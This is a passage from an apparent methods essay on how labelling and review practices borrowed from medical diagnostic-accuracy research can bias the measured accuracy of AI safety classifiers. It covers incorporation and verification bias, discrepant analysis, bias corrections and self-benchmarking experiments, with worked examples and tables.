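A test for whooping cough shows the same effect in real patients. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 people with severe coughing fits, 27 of whom had the disease. The traditional reference standard, bacterial culture, detected only 8 of the 27. A newer test for the bacteria's DNA detected 10, a sensitivity of 37%. Judged against culture alone, its apparent sensitivity was 62.5%, because it detected 5 of the 8 patients with positive cultures. If the two tests' errors were independent, it would have detected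 about 3 of those 8, so the inflation comes from about two patients. The 37% may also be too high because of incorporation bias, since the investigators appear to have used the DNA test, along with culture and a blood test, to decide who had the disease.

Even a moderate correlation between the errors of the index test and those of the reference standard can inflate the index test's apparent sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the reference standard detects half of all cases and never gives a false positive. When the errors are independent, the index test's apparent sensitivity equals its true sensitivity of 80%. When the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

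However, correlated errors do not always inflate a score. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* questions the common view that they do. In the worked example, if both covariances rise from zero in proportion, apparent sensitivity reaches its true value at 28% of the maximum overlap and apparent specificity at 56%. Between those points, apparent sensitivity is too high and apparent specificity is too low.

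Uncertainty about the direction of the bias also limits what a developer can conclude from a poor score. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether X-rays could detect a blocked brain shunt, a tube that drains fluid. The measured sensitivity was inadequate even though the surgeons who made the final diagnosis had used the X-rays, which should have inflated it. The study was therefore good evidence against relying on X-rays. A poor score on a generated test is weaker evidence against a classifier, because random label errors could have caused some of the apparent mistakes.

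The distortion can be much larger when harmful items are rare, as they are when a developer uses a model to label ordinary traffic. With the classifier and labels from the example, but only 100 harmful items in 10,000, the labels mark 585 items as harmful, and 495 of those are actually harmless. The classifier's apparent sensitivity is 21% if the errors are independent and 98% if they overlap as much as possible. It now mainly measures whether the classifier and the labelling model raise the same false alarms.

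Statistical corrections can make accuracy estimates worse. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods that adjust a test's measured accuracy when the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity are known. Staquet and colleagues' method recovered the true values in simulations with independent errors. Both methods failed when the errors were substantially correlated. The table shows the results of applying Staquet's method to the balanced test set of 1,000 items, where the true values are 80% and 90%.

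| Overlap between errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 76.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Half the maximum | 82.9% | 89.3% | 87.4% | 97.4% |
| Maximum | 89.5% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 104.7% |

At half the maximum overlap, the uncorrected figures are within three points of the true values, and the correction moves both further away. At the maximum, the correction produces an impossible specificity. According to the review *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, such corrections can be useful when researchers have reliable information about the reference standard's errors and how they correlate with the index test's errors. A developer who has only the pipeline's labels doesn't have reliable information about either.

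### Does the policy make the labels correct?

An operator might reply that generated labels cannot be wrong in this way if the generator follows the policy, because the policy defines what is harmful.

Whoever owns the policy decides what counts as harmful, as the operator says, but the generator has to interpret the rules and then write text that fits its interpretation. It can make mistakes at both steps. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rules in ordinary language can be ambiguous both in how they are written and in how they are applied. Legal systems have procedures for handling both problems, which methods for aligning AI systems with written rules generally lack.

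In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a rule says that a customer-service agent must give a set response if a user "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". While planning varied examples, the pipeline added a condition to the rule, that a message with a word swapped for its opposite does not count as a repeat. The generator then wrote a dialogue in which a customer asks whether adding selections to a combined bet increases the possible payout, whether adding them decreases it, and whether removing them decreases it. The intended label was that the customer had not repeated the message too often.

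The two judges disagreed about this dialogue, and each reversed its verdict in the second round. One objected that all three questions were versions of one question. The generator then rewrote the dialogue to avoid the dispute. Both judges and the generator were GPT-5-mini, so the same model had applied the same rule in two ways. Mazza and Levi analysed 1,350 debates from the plan-checking task, and in more than 30% of them at least one judge rejected the intended label at some stage.

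Agreement between the judges does not settle what the policy means either. In a debate about health advice, one judge first classified a factual explanation of vaccine ingredients as advice. It changed its label after the other participants argued that advice has to recommend something. That reading is sensible, but nobody had asked an operator, and one worried about medical liability might prefer the broader reading.

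A developer can test the operator's claim by giving the policy's owner a random sample of the generated items, without the labels, and asking them to label each one according to the policy's text. Some time later, the owner labels the same items again. If the generated labels follow from the policy, the owner's labels should differ from them about as rarely as the owner's two sets of labels differ from each other.

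The operator could instead adopt the model's interpretation as the official policy. Labels that the model assigned after reading the finished text would then be correct by definition, though labels taken from the generator's instructions could still fail to match the text. When Mazza and Levi trained a classifier on unchecked examples, its accuracy was only 65% even on generated test items, compared with 99% when the judges had checked the training examples. Accuracy was also 65% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. Under such a policy, a high score would show only that the classifier imitates the model well. That may be enough for an operator who wants a cheaper substitute for GPT-5-mini, but it is weak evidence that the classifier enforces the rule as people in the company understand it.

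### What blind relabelling can repair

Human reviewers can correct many of these errors if they see neither the classifier's output nor the pipeline's label. Hiding the pipeline's label matters because Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers tend to accept plausible suggestions. The human check on Mazza and Levi's generated test sets is therefore weaker if the annotator could see the intended label.

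Blind review need not take longer. Schroeder and colleagues' unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, while those who saw suggestions spent between 66 and 91 seconds. The second group may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Reviewers who work from the policy's text can identify items that do not match the generator's instructions and labels that depend on an odd interpretation of a rule. They cannot add the kinds of harmful text that the generator never wrote. They also cannot resolve an ambiguity in the policy, but the policy's owner can see from their frequent disagreements which rules need rewriting.

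Reviewers make mistakes as well. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that between 6% and 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined were wrong. When a language model was more than 95% confident that a human label was wrong, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Even trained reviewers can disagree on subjective questions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three of them rate the quality of each model response, and their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure probably understates their consistency, since most ratings were similar and all three reviewers gave the same rating 81% of the time.

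Human errors can therefore make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose the developer in the worked example replaces the labels whose errors overlap most with the classifier's. The new human labels are just as error-prone, but their errors are independent of the classifier's. Apparent sensitivity falls from 89.5% to 76.3%. The old labels had inflated it by 9.5 points, and the reviewers' mistakes account for the rest of the 13-point fall. If three such reviewers label every item independently and the developer uses the majority label, apparent sensitivity is 79.5% and apparent specificity is 88.1%, both close to the true values.

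A majority vote helps much less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. A classifier, the model that labelled its training data and three reviewers without chemistry training may all misclassify a request for help with a dangerous chemical process as routine technical work. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points out that using human labels to correct a model's annotations cannot remove systematic errors in the human labels. For such requests, the developer needs reviewers who know the subject.

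## Verification bias: which cases ever get a true label

Reviewers can correct labels only for the cases they see. In medicine, a positive test result often determines who gets the definitive examination, and in classifier work, a flag often determines which exchanges a person reads. Verification bias arises when researchers calculate accuracy without accounting for this selection.

### Partial and differential verification

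A study has partial verification bias when patients who test positive are more likely to get the reference standard and the study counts only patients who got it. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen predicts appendicitis in children. The reference standard was an inflamed appendix at surgery, so all 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, which makes the sign look worthless, with an apparent sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 5%.

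But surgeons rarely operate on a child who doesn't have this pain. The study therefore left out most children with neither the pain nor appendicitis, who would have counted as true negatives, and this lowered specificity. It also left out any child who had appendicitis without the pain and never had surgery. Those children would have counted as false negatives, so their absence raised sensitivity. Partial verification usually has these two effects.

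The researchers could instead have included every child with suspected appendicitis and followed up those who had no surgery. The study would then have had two reference standards, surgery and follow-up, and differential verification bias arises when such standards can disagree. Mild appendicitis sometimes clears up untreated. A child with mild appendicitis and pain has surgery and counts as a true positive, while a child with the same illness but no pain goes home, recovers and counts as a true negative. The sign appears to be right in both cases, so the study would overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

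Differential verification lowers both sensitivity and specificity if a disease becomes detectable only later. An early case that tests positive is examined immediately, and because the examination finds nothing, the case counts as a false positive. An early case that tests negative is found during follow-up and counts as a false negative.

Kohn and colleagues also describe a study of whether being able to straighten an injured elbow rules out a fracture. Of 958 adults, 647 could not straighten the arm, and all of them had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had an X-ray, which showed a fracture in 2. The other 253 had clinical follow-up, and 3 of them had elbow problems. Counting those 3 as fractures, 98.4% of the people who could straighten their arm had no fracture. If X-rays had found fractures in the 253 at the same rate as in the 58, there would have been about six more, and the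 figure would have been 96.5%.

That difference matters because doctors wanted at least 97% before relying on the test to rule out fractures. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the elbow data using 181 patients who had an X-ray even though they could straighten their arm, and its estimate was also below 97%. Both reanalyses assume that doctors chose these patients more or less at random. If doctors X-rayed the elbows that worried them most, the true number of missed fractures is lower than estimated.

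It isn't always obvious which reference standard is better. De Groot and colleagues point out that doctors may care less whether an appendix contains inflamed cells than whether the patient will recover without surgery. They recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each standard.

### Reviewing only flagged traffic

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000,000 exchanges and flags 1,000. Human reviewers read all 1,000 and find that 400 are harmful. The operator now knows that the positive predictive value is 40%, but has no information about sensitivity, because nobody has reviewed the other 999,000. If the operator used only the reviewed exchanges, sensitivity would come out as 100% and specificity as zero, however good or bad the classifier was.

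An operator may learn about some misses from user complaints. Treating every other unflagged exchange as harmless is a form of differential verification, because flagged exchanges are labeled by human review and the rest by whether anyone complained. If a classifier caught 400 harmful exchanges and missed another 400, and users reported 10 of the misses, its apparent sensitivity would be 400 out of 410, or 98%, but its true sensitivity would be 50%. Complaints are an especially poor standard for misuse, since someone who wanted help with a crime is unlikely to report getting it.

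Suppose the reviewers also read a random 5,000 of the unflagged exchanges and find that 2 are harmful. Among the exchanges they read, the classifier flagged 400 of the 402 harmful ones, for a sensitivity of 99.5%, and let through 4,998 of the 5,598 harmless ones, for a specificity of 89.3%. Both figures are badly wrong because the reviewers read every flagged exchange but only about 1 in 200 of the others.

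### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. For each test result, it uses the cases with a true label to estimate how many of the remaining cases are positive.

Let T = 1 mean that the classifier flagged an exchange, D = 1 that the exchange is truly harmful, and V = 1 that someone reviewed it. By Bayes' theorem, sensitivity is

P(T=1 | D=1) = P(T=1) × P(D=1 | T=1) / [P(T=1) × P(D=1 | T=1) + P(T=0) × P(D=1 | T=0)].

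The operator's logs give P(T=1) and P(T=0), the shares of traffic that the classifier flagged and let through. The operator doesn't know how much of each group is harmful, so the correction uses the harmful share among the reviewed exchanges, P(D=1 | T, V=1), in place of P(D=1 | T). Let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and let a and b be the harmful shares that reviewers found in each group. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the total number of exchanges then gives

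corrected sensitivity = F × a / (F × a + U × b).

The same steps for harmless exchanges give

corrected specificity = U × (1 − b) / [U × (1 − b) + F × (1 − a)].

In the example, the classifier flagged 400 harmful exchanges (F × a = 1,000 × 0.4) and missed about 400 (U × b = 999,000 × 0.0004). The corrected sensitivity is therefore 50%, and the corrected specificity is 99.94%. The positive predictive value is still 40%, because reviewers read every flagged exchange.

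Corrections this large also occur with real data. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of a heart scan for coronary artery disease, in which the definitive test was an invasive examination of the arteries. Doctors may be more likely to order that examination after an abnormal scan. Before correction, the scan had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. The Begg and Greenes formula changed these to 65% and 67%.

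### What the correction assumes

The formula is valid only if P(D=1 | T, V=1) equals P(D=1 | T). That is, among exchanges with the same classifier result, harmful and harmless ones must be equally likely to be reviewed.

Operators can relax this assumption if they record the features that influence review, estimate the numbers of caught and missed harmful exchanges separately for each combination of features, and add up the results. Suppose reviewers look more closely at the 9,000 unflagged exchanges that scored just below the classifier's threshold. They read 900 of these and find 18 harmful ones, which implies 180 misses. They also read 4,500 of the other 990,000 unflagged exchanges and find 1, which implies 220. The total is 400 misses, and the sensitivity is again 50%. An operator who ignored the scores and treated all 5,400 reviewed exchanges as a random sample would estimate about 3,500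 misses and a sensitivity of 10%.

Review can also depend on something nobody recorded, such as a moderator's hunch. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test for this with the data they have. But they can calculate how much it would matter. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes an extension by Zhou that uses the ratio of the probabilities of verification for people with and without the disease. Researchers rarely know this ratio, so they try a range of values. If harmful unflagged exchanges were ten times as likely to reach a reviewer as harmless ones, the 2 misses in 5,000 would imply only about 40 in all unflagged traffic, and the classifier's sensitivity would be 91% instead of 50%.

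Random selection avoids the problem, because the operator sets each exchange's chance of review in advance. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design for algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians read the records of every patient the algorithm identifies and of a random sample of the others. Each sampled patient then stands for a known number of patients whose records are not read, as each sampled unflagged exchange in the worked example stands for about 200.

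### When reviewers find only a few misses

A random sample can still give a very imprecise estimate. With 2 harmful exchanges in 5,000, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share runs from about 0.005% to 0.14%. The classifier could therefore have missed between about 50 and 1,440 harmful exchanges, which puts its sensitivity between about 22% and 89%. Tang and colleagues' approximate method gives a similar range, 20% to 80%.

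A single extra miss changes the estimate considerably.

| Harmful exchanges among the 5,000 | Estimated misses in all traffic | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 67% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% |
| 3 | 599 | 40% |
| 4 | 799 | 33% |

Even if reviewers found no misses, up to about 0.06% of unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, so sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) showed that corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on a single false negative. In one study of a test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The researchers found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one false negative would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study had 32 false negatives and a corrected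 sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive test. The true area under the curve was 0.75. The corrected estimates averaged close to that, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, so researchers would often have been too confident in their results.

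Reviewers' mistakes matter more when misses are rare. If reviewers wrongly label even 1 in 5,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, one of the two apparent misses is probably harmless, and the estimated sensitivity should be 67%. A second review of every apparent miss would catch many of these mistakes with little extra work, but it would not find harmful exchanges that the reviewers had labeled harmless.

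Reading more unflagged exchanges narrows the interval, but at this rate reviewers would have to read about 2,500 to find one miss. Tang and colleagues improved precision by sampling more heavily where an algorithm's risk scores suggested that misses were concentrated, but this helped little when the scores predicted misses poorly.

### Keeping only the generated items that a model confirms

Filtering generated items through a judge model is also a form of selective verification, because the judge's verdict, instead of the classifier's, determines which items are included in the test. This filtering can raise scores by removing hard cases.

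Suppose a generator writes 1,000 harmful items and labels them all correctly, and a judge then filters out any item whose label it doesn't confirm. The classifier under test would catch 800 of the 1,000. The judge confirms 95% of those 800 but only half of the 200 the classifier would miss. The test set then contains 760 harmful items that the classifier catches and 100 that it misses, so its measured sensitivity is 88% instead of 80%. If the classifier were also the only judge, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, because the filter would have removed every item it missed.

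Filtering can inflate measured specificity in the same way. Harmless items that look dangerous may confuse both the judge and the classifier, so filtering them out leaves fewer false alarms in the test. Partial verification in medicine usually has the opposite effect, lowering measured specificity because many true negatives never get the definitive test.

A developer who keeps the discarded items can apply the Begg and Greenes method with the judge's verdict as the recorded feature. In the example, the judge rejected 40 harmful items that the classifier catches and 100 that it misses. If people labelled a random half of all the rejected items, they would expect to find about 20 of the caught items and 50 of the missed ones. Counting each of these harmful items twice and adding them to the confirmed items brings the estimated sensitivity back to 80%. People should also check a sample of the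 confirmed items, since the judge may have accepted some wrong labels.

### Re-examining only the apparent errors

When a classifier disagrees with a test label, the label may be wrong, so developers sometimes recheck the classifier's apparent errors, as HaloGuard 1.0's developers did. This lets them correct wrong labels, but nobody checks the items on which the classifier and the label agree.

Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, use a further test to settle the disagreements, and then recalculate the new test's accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it in its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. The guidance gives an invented example with 220 patients, in which a perfect reference standard settles the disagreements.

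| New test | Older test | Patients | Patients who truly have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test detects 40 of 44 cases, or 90.9%, when judged against the older test. The researchers then re-examine the nine disagreements. The reference standard supports the new test in eight of them, so the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%. Its true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%. Re-examining only the disagreements could not uncover the six cases that both tests missed, and it moved the estimate further from the true value.

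This procedure cannot lower the overall score. If the re-examination supports the new test, an apparent error becomes a correct answer, and if it supports the older test, nothing changes. No correct answer can become an error, because nobody re-examines the cases where the two tests agree. As the FDA points out, agreement would improve even if researchers settled the disagreements by flipping a coin.

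Using a better method to settle disagreements does not remove the bias. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) argued that the estimates remain too high even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. If the test is imperfect, the final estimate can occasionally be too low, because the original score may have been too low and the re-examination may not raise it enough. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the proportion of abnormal specimens.

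Medical researchers still differ in how they use these retests. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports retests of 62 disagreements, after which the panel's agreement with positive results rose to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports what the retests found but leaves the main results unchanged.

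For a safety classifier, the damage depends on how much its errors overlap with those in the labels. The next table uses the balanced 1,000-item test set from the earlier example of shared errors, where the classifier has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. In this example, reviewers settle every disagreement correctly.

| Overlap between errors | Sensitivity before review | Sensitivity after review | Specificity before review | Specificity after review |
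|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 76.3% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 90.6% |
| Half the maximum | 82.9% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| Maximum | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

When the errors are independent, re-examination brings sensitivity and specificity within two points of their true values, so the practice is not always harmful. At half the maximum overlap, it raises sensitivity, which was already too high, and moves specificity from slightly below its true value to three points above it. At the maximum, the classifier is wrong about every mislabelled item, so the reviewers find no label errors among the disagreements. The developer could easily conclude that the labels are sound, although 75 are wrong.

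The FDA advises applying a true reference standard to at least some of the cases on which the two tests agree. In the example with half the maximum overlap, about 5% of the agreements are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about ten shared errors. The developer can then use the Begg and Greenes method, with the original label as the recorded feature, to estimate how many shared errors remain among the unreviewed agreements. The developer should mix agreements and disagreements in the review so that reviewers cannot guess which items are in dispute.

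## What flawed designs did to measured accuracy in medicine

The examples of spectrum, incorporation and verification bias so far come from single studies and invented numbers, which cannot establish how much a flawed design usually changes a test's measured accuracy. Medical researchers have tried to measure this by comparing many studies of the same test, some with a particular flaw and some without it.

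### Putting a number on a flaw

These comparisons need one number for each study's accuracy, and researchers often use the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that an ill person tests positive, divided by the odds that a healthy person does:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [(1 − specificity) / specificity].

If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the odds of a positive result are 4 to 1 for an ill person and 1 to 9 for a healthy one, so the ratio of the two odds is 36. A test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1.

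The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a given design flaw, divided by the ratio in studies of the same test that lack the flaw. A value above 1 means that the test looks more accurate in the flawed studies.

Lijmer and colleagues published such a comparison in 1999, using 184 studies of 218 tests. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) repeated it with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. The tests ranged from physical signs to laboratory tests and scans. The researchers recorded up to 15 design features for each study, then fitted a regression of the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio on the test, the threshold for a positive result and each design feature. Including the features in one regression helps to separate the effect of one flaw from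 the effects of others in the same study.

The table gives the main results of both analyses, with 95% confidence intervals. Pavlou and colleagues present most of these figures together. The last column applies the 2006 estimate to a test with a true sensitivity of 80%, assuming its specificity stays at 90%.

| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues | How 80% sensitivity would look |
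|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5), all separate control groups | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 95% |
| Other case-control designs | not separated | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 81% |
| Non-consecutive patients | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 86% |
| Retrospective data | no association | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 86% |
| Differential verification | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | 86% |
| Partial verification | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 81% |
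| Incorporation | not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | 85% |
| Patients chosen by referral for the test | not studied | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 67% |

### How solid the largest effect is

The 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls is the most striking figure but the least certain. A bias of that size would make a sensitivity of 80% look like 95%, but the confidence interval allows anything from 71% to 99%. Only 5 of the 487 studies used this design, and they covered two tests. The design greatly inflated the measured accuracy of a blood test for certain bacterial infections but had a much smaller effect on that of the CAGE questionnaire, which screens for alcohol problems.

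Lijmer and colleagues' estimate of 3.0 has a much narrower interval, partly because they assumed that a flaw has the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary between tests, which is more realistic. An earlier analysis of 705 studies found no association between case-control design and accuracy.

Some of this disagreement may come from grouping different designs together. Spectrum bias depends on which people the investigators choose, and in a case-control study they can choose well or badly. In the 2006 analysis, the 37 case-control studies that did not pair severe cases with healthy controls had a relative odds ratio of only 1.1, although that interval is wide too. One modelling study drew its cases and controls from a group of 1,295 consecutive patients with suspected blood clots, and its accuracy estimates matched those for the whole group.

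*Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pooled evaluations of tests for IgM antibodies to chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The 10 evaluations that used a case-control design had an average sensitivity of 93.1% and specificity of 99.3%. The 38 that used cohort or mixed designs had averages of 83.2% and 96.1%. A laboratory relying on the case-control figures would expect to miss about 7% of infections, compared with about 17% based on the other studies. For tests of IgG, another type of antibody, sensitivity was about the same in both groups, and only specificity differed clearly.

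All these comparisons are observational. Researchers who recruit healthy controls may also use different equipment, work in different hospitals or study a test at an earlier stage of its development, and a regression can adjust only for the differences they report. Reporting was poor in the 2006 sample. For example, 216 of the 487 studies did not report whether the people reading the tests were blinded.

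### Flaws that push in both directions

Rutjes and colleagues suggest a reason why the two analyses differ on non-consecutive recruitment. Investigators who pick their patients may leave out complicated cases, which makes a test look more accurate. But if the reference standard is expensive or invasive, they may leave out the obvious cases, which makes the test look less accurate.

A similar explanation may account for the low figure of 0.5 for studies that recruited patients because a doctor had referred them for the index test. Doctors may treat the clearest cases without ordering the test and may never order it for people who are unlikely to be ill, which leaves patients who are harder to classify. The same could happen to a safety classifier if an operator puts a keyword filter in front of it. The filter would remove the explicit requests, and the classifier's sensitivity to the remaining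 harmful ones would probably be lower than in a test on unfiltered traffic.

The figures for partial verification are close to 1, but they can hide a harmful bias, because its opposite effects on sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in the odds ratio. In the earlier example, reviewers read every flagged exchange but only 5,000 of the others. The apparent sensitivity and specificity were 99.5% and 89.3%, and the corrected values were 50% and 99.94%, yet the diagnostic odds ratio is about 1,665 in both cases. Reading only a sample of the unflagged exchanges shrinks the counts of false negatives and true negatives by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

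### Which biases have empirical support

In *Updating QUADAS*, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues found 101 studies of these biases published up to 2010, including experiments, single accuracy studies and mathematical models as well as meta-analyses. They counted how many provided evidence of each bias, either from real data or from theory.

| Source of bias or variation | Effect in real data | Effect in theory | No effect found |
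|---|---|---|---|
| Disease severity | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Distorted selection of participants | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Partial verification | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Imperfect reference standard | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Differential verification | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Readers knew the other test's result | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Incorporation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Handling of unclear results | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These counts weight small and large studies equally and leave out the size of the effect. Still, the evidence on severity is unusually consistent, with 11 of the 13 studies finding higher sensitivity when the disease was more severe.

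The final version of the review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2013), extended the search to October 2011. It found consistent evidence for the effects of case-control design, the choice of reference standard, both kinds of verification bias, and the prevalence and severity of disease. Incorporation bias was not among them. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

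The case for incorporation bias rests mainly on logic, and how much the bias matters in practice is uncertain. Rutjes and colleagues had only 24 studies with this flaw, and their estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in the odds ratio is compatible with no effect or with a nearly threefold increase. Whiting and colleagues found one other analysis, which reported higher sensitivity but lower specificity, although the bias would be expected to raise both. The size of the effect probably depends on how much weight the index test carries in the diagnosis, which may have varied widely between studies. For machine-generated labels, the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is more direct evidence because it compared annotators' labels for the same excerpts with and without GPT-4's suggestions.

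A lack of evidence can also mean that nobody has done the right study yet. The meta-analysis of heart scans described earlier, in which accuracy was higher when researchers left out unreadable results, appeared in 2012, after the search had ended.

### A precedent outside the clinic

Researchers have also applied this framework to a police test. In the United States, a specially trained officer may examine a driver suspected of taking drugs and give an opinion on whether the driver is impaired and by what type of drug. Prosecutors cite three validation studies of this test, known as Bigelow, Compton and Adler. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) assessed them with QUADAS, a checklist of 14 questions about the design of accuracy studies.

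Bigelow's laboratory study had a spectrum problem. Its main results came from volunteers who had taken three to six times the usual prescription dose, and officers were less accurate at lower doses for every drug tested at more than one dose. The other two were field studies, but they included only drivers whom police had already arrested. Averages across drugs also hid large differences. In Compton's study, sensitivity was 91% for PCP, a hallucinogen, and 19% for cocaine.

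Compton reported that when officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, blood tests found such drugs 94% of the time. But 162 of the 173 drivers in the calculation, or 94%, had drugs in their blood. Kane points out that an officer who tossed a coin for each driver would also have been right 94% of the time when the coin came up "drugs". An officer who named the wrong type of drug still counted as correct if the laboratory found another type.

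The coin comparison may be a little unfair to the officers. According to Kane, the study tested the blood only of drivers the officers judged to be on drugs. If the officers had cleared some drug-free drivers, the sample would have excluded them, and the 94% would partly reflect the officers' skill. The study cannot show whether this happened because it has no proper count of true or false negatives. An operator who reviews only flagged exchanges has the same problem.

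Kane also finds incorporation bias in all three studies, because a roadside sobriety test was both part of the officer's examination and the proof of impairment. This is a good objection to the claim that the drivers were impaired, but it has less force against the reported percentages, which compared officers' opinions with laboratory results or with a record of the doses given. Kane extracted and assessed the data alone, so a second reviewer might have answered some of the 14 questions differently. Kane concludes that the studies fail to validate the procedure, which leaves open how accurate it is.

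### What carries over to safety classifiers

The same errors can arise whenever a procedure sorts cases into two groups and its results are checked against labels, but their direction can differ. A medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls tends to overstate both sensitivity and specificity, whereas a generated test full of borderline harmless prompts, like the one in the earlier invented example, understates specificity.

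Medical researchers also face a shortage of cases when a condition is rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so uncommon that the researchers had to recruit affected and unaffected children separately, although experts advise against this design except in the earliest evaluations of a test. Before launch, a developer may likewise have no better option than to collect rare harmful requests separately from harmless ones. The blood-clot study suggests that after launch, the developer can include extra harmful cases without distorting sensitivity, as long as they are representative of the harmful exchanges in real traffic.

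The effect sizes from medicine do not carry over to classifiers. Suppose a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on a generated test, and an operator tries to correct for easy cases by dividing the odds ratio by 4.9. With specificity held at 99%, the corrected sensitivity would be 95%. Dividing by the two ends of the confidence interval for that 4.9 would give 73% and 99%, a range too wide to guide a decision. This range reflects only the uncertainty about the average effect in medicine, and the effect there also differed greatly between two tests.

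There is also reason to expect different effects in classifiers. A blood test does not learn from the patients in the study, but a classifier trained on a generator's output can learn patterns specific to that generator, which can then raise its test score. The closest flaw in the 2006 analysis is choosing the cut-off for a positive result after seeing the data, which had a relative odds ratio of 1.3 (interval 0.8 to 1.9). Choosing a cut-off fits one number to the study's patients, while training a classifier fits millions or billions of parameters.

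Medical studies also have no equivalent of an attacker, who can reword a blocked request and try again. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer attempts. A representative sample of last month's traffic could therefore overstate the classifier's sensitivity next month, even in a study with none of the design flaws that these analyses measured.

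## Experiments that change who wrote the test set

The effect sizes from medicine do not carry over to classifiers, so estimates have to come from experiments on language models. Researchers can change who wrote the test set and keep everything else the same.

### Models tested on their own texts

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests for each other. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction from prompts that specified a topic, style and length. All three models then translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

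For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from best to worst and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. They defined self-bias as

self-bias of model A = A's average rank on its own test − the mean of A's average ranks on the other models' tests.

A negative self-bias means a model does better on its own test than on the others. For example, when each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, Gemini had an average rank of 1.222 on its own test, 1.509 on GPT-4.1's and 1.457 on Claude's. Its self-bias was 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2, or −0.261.

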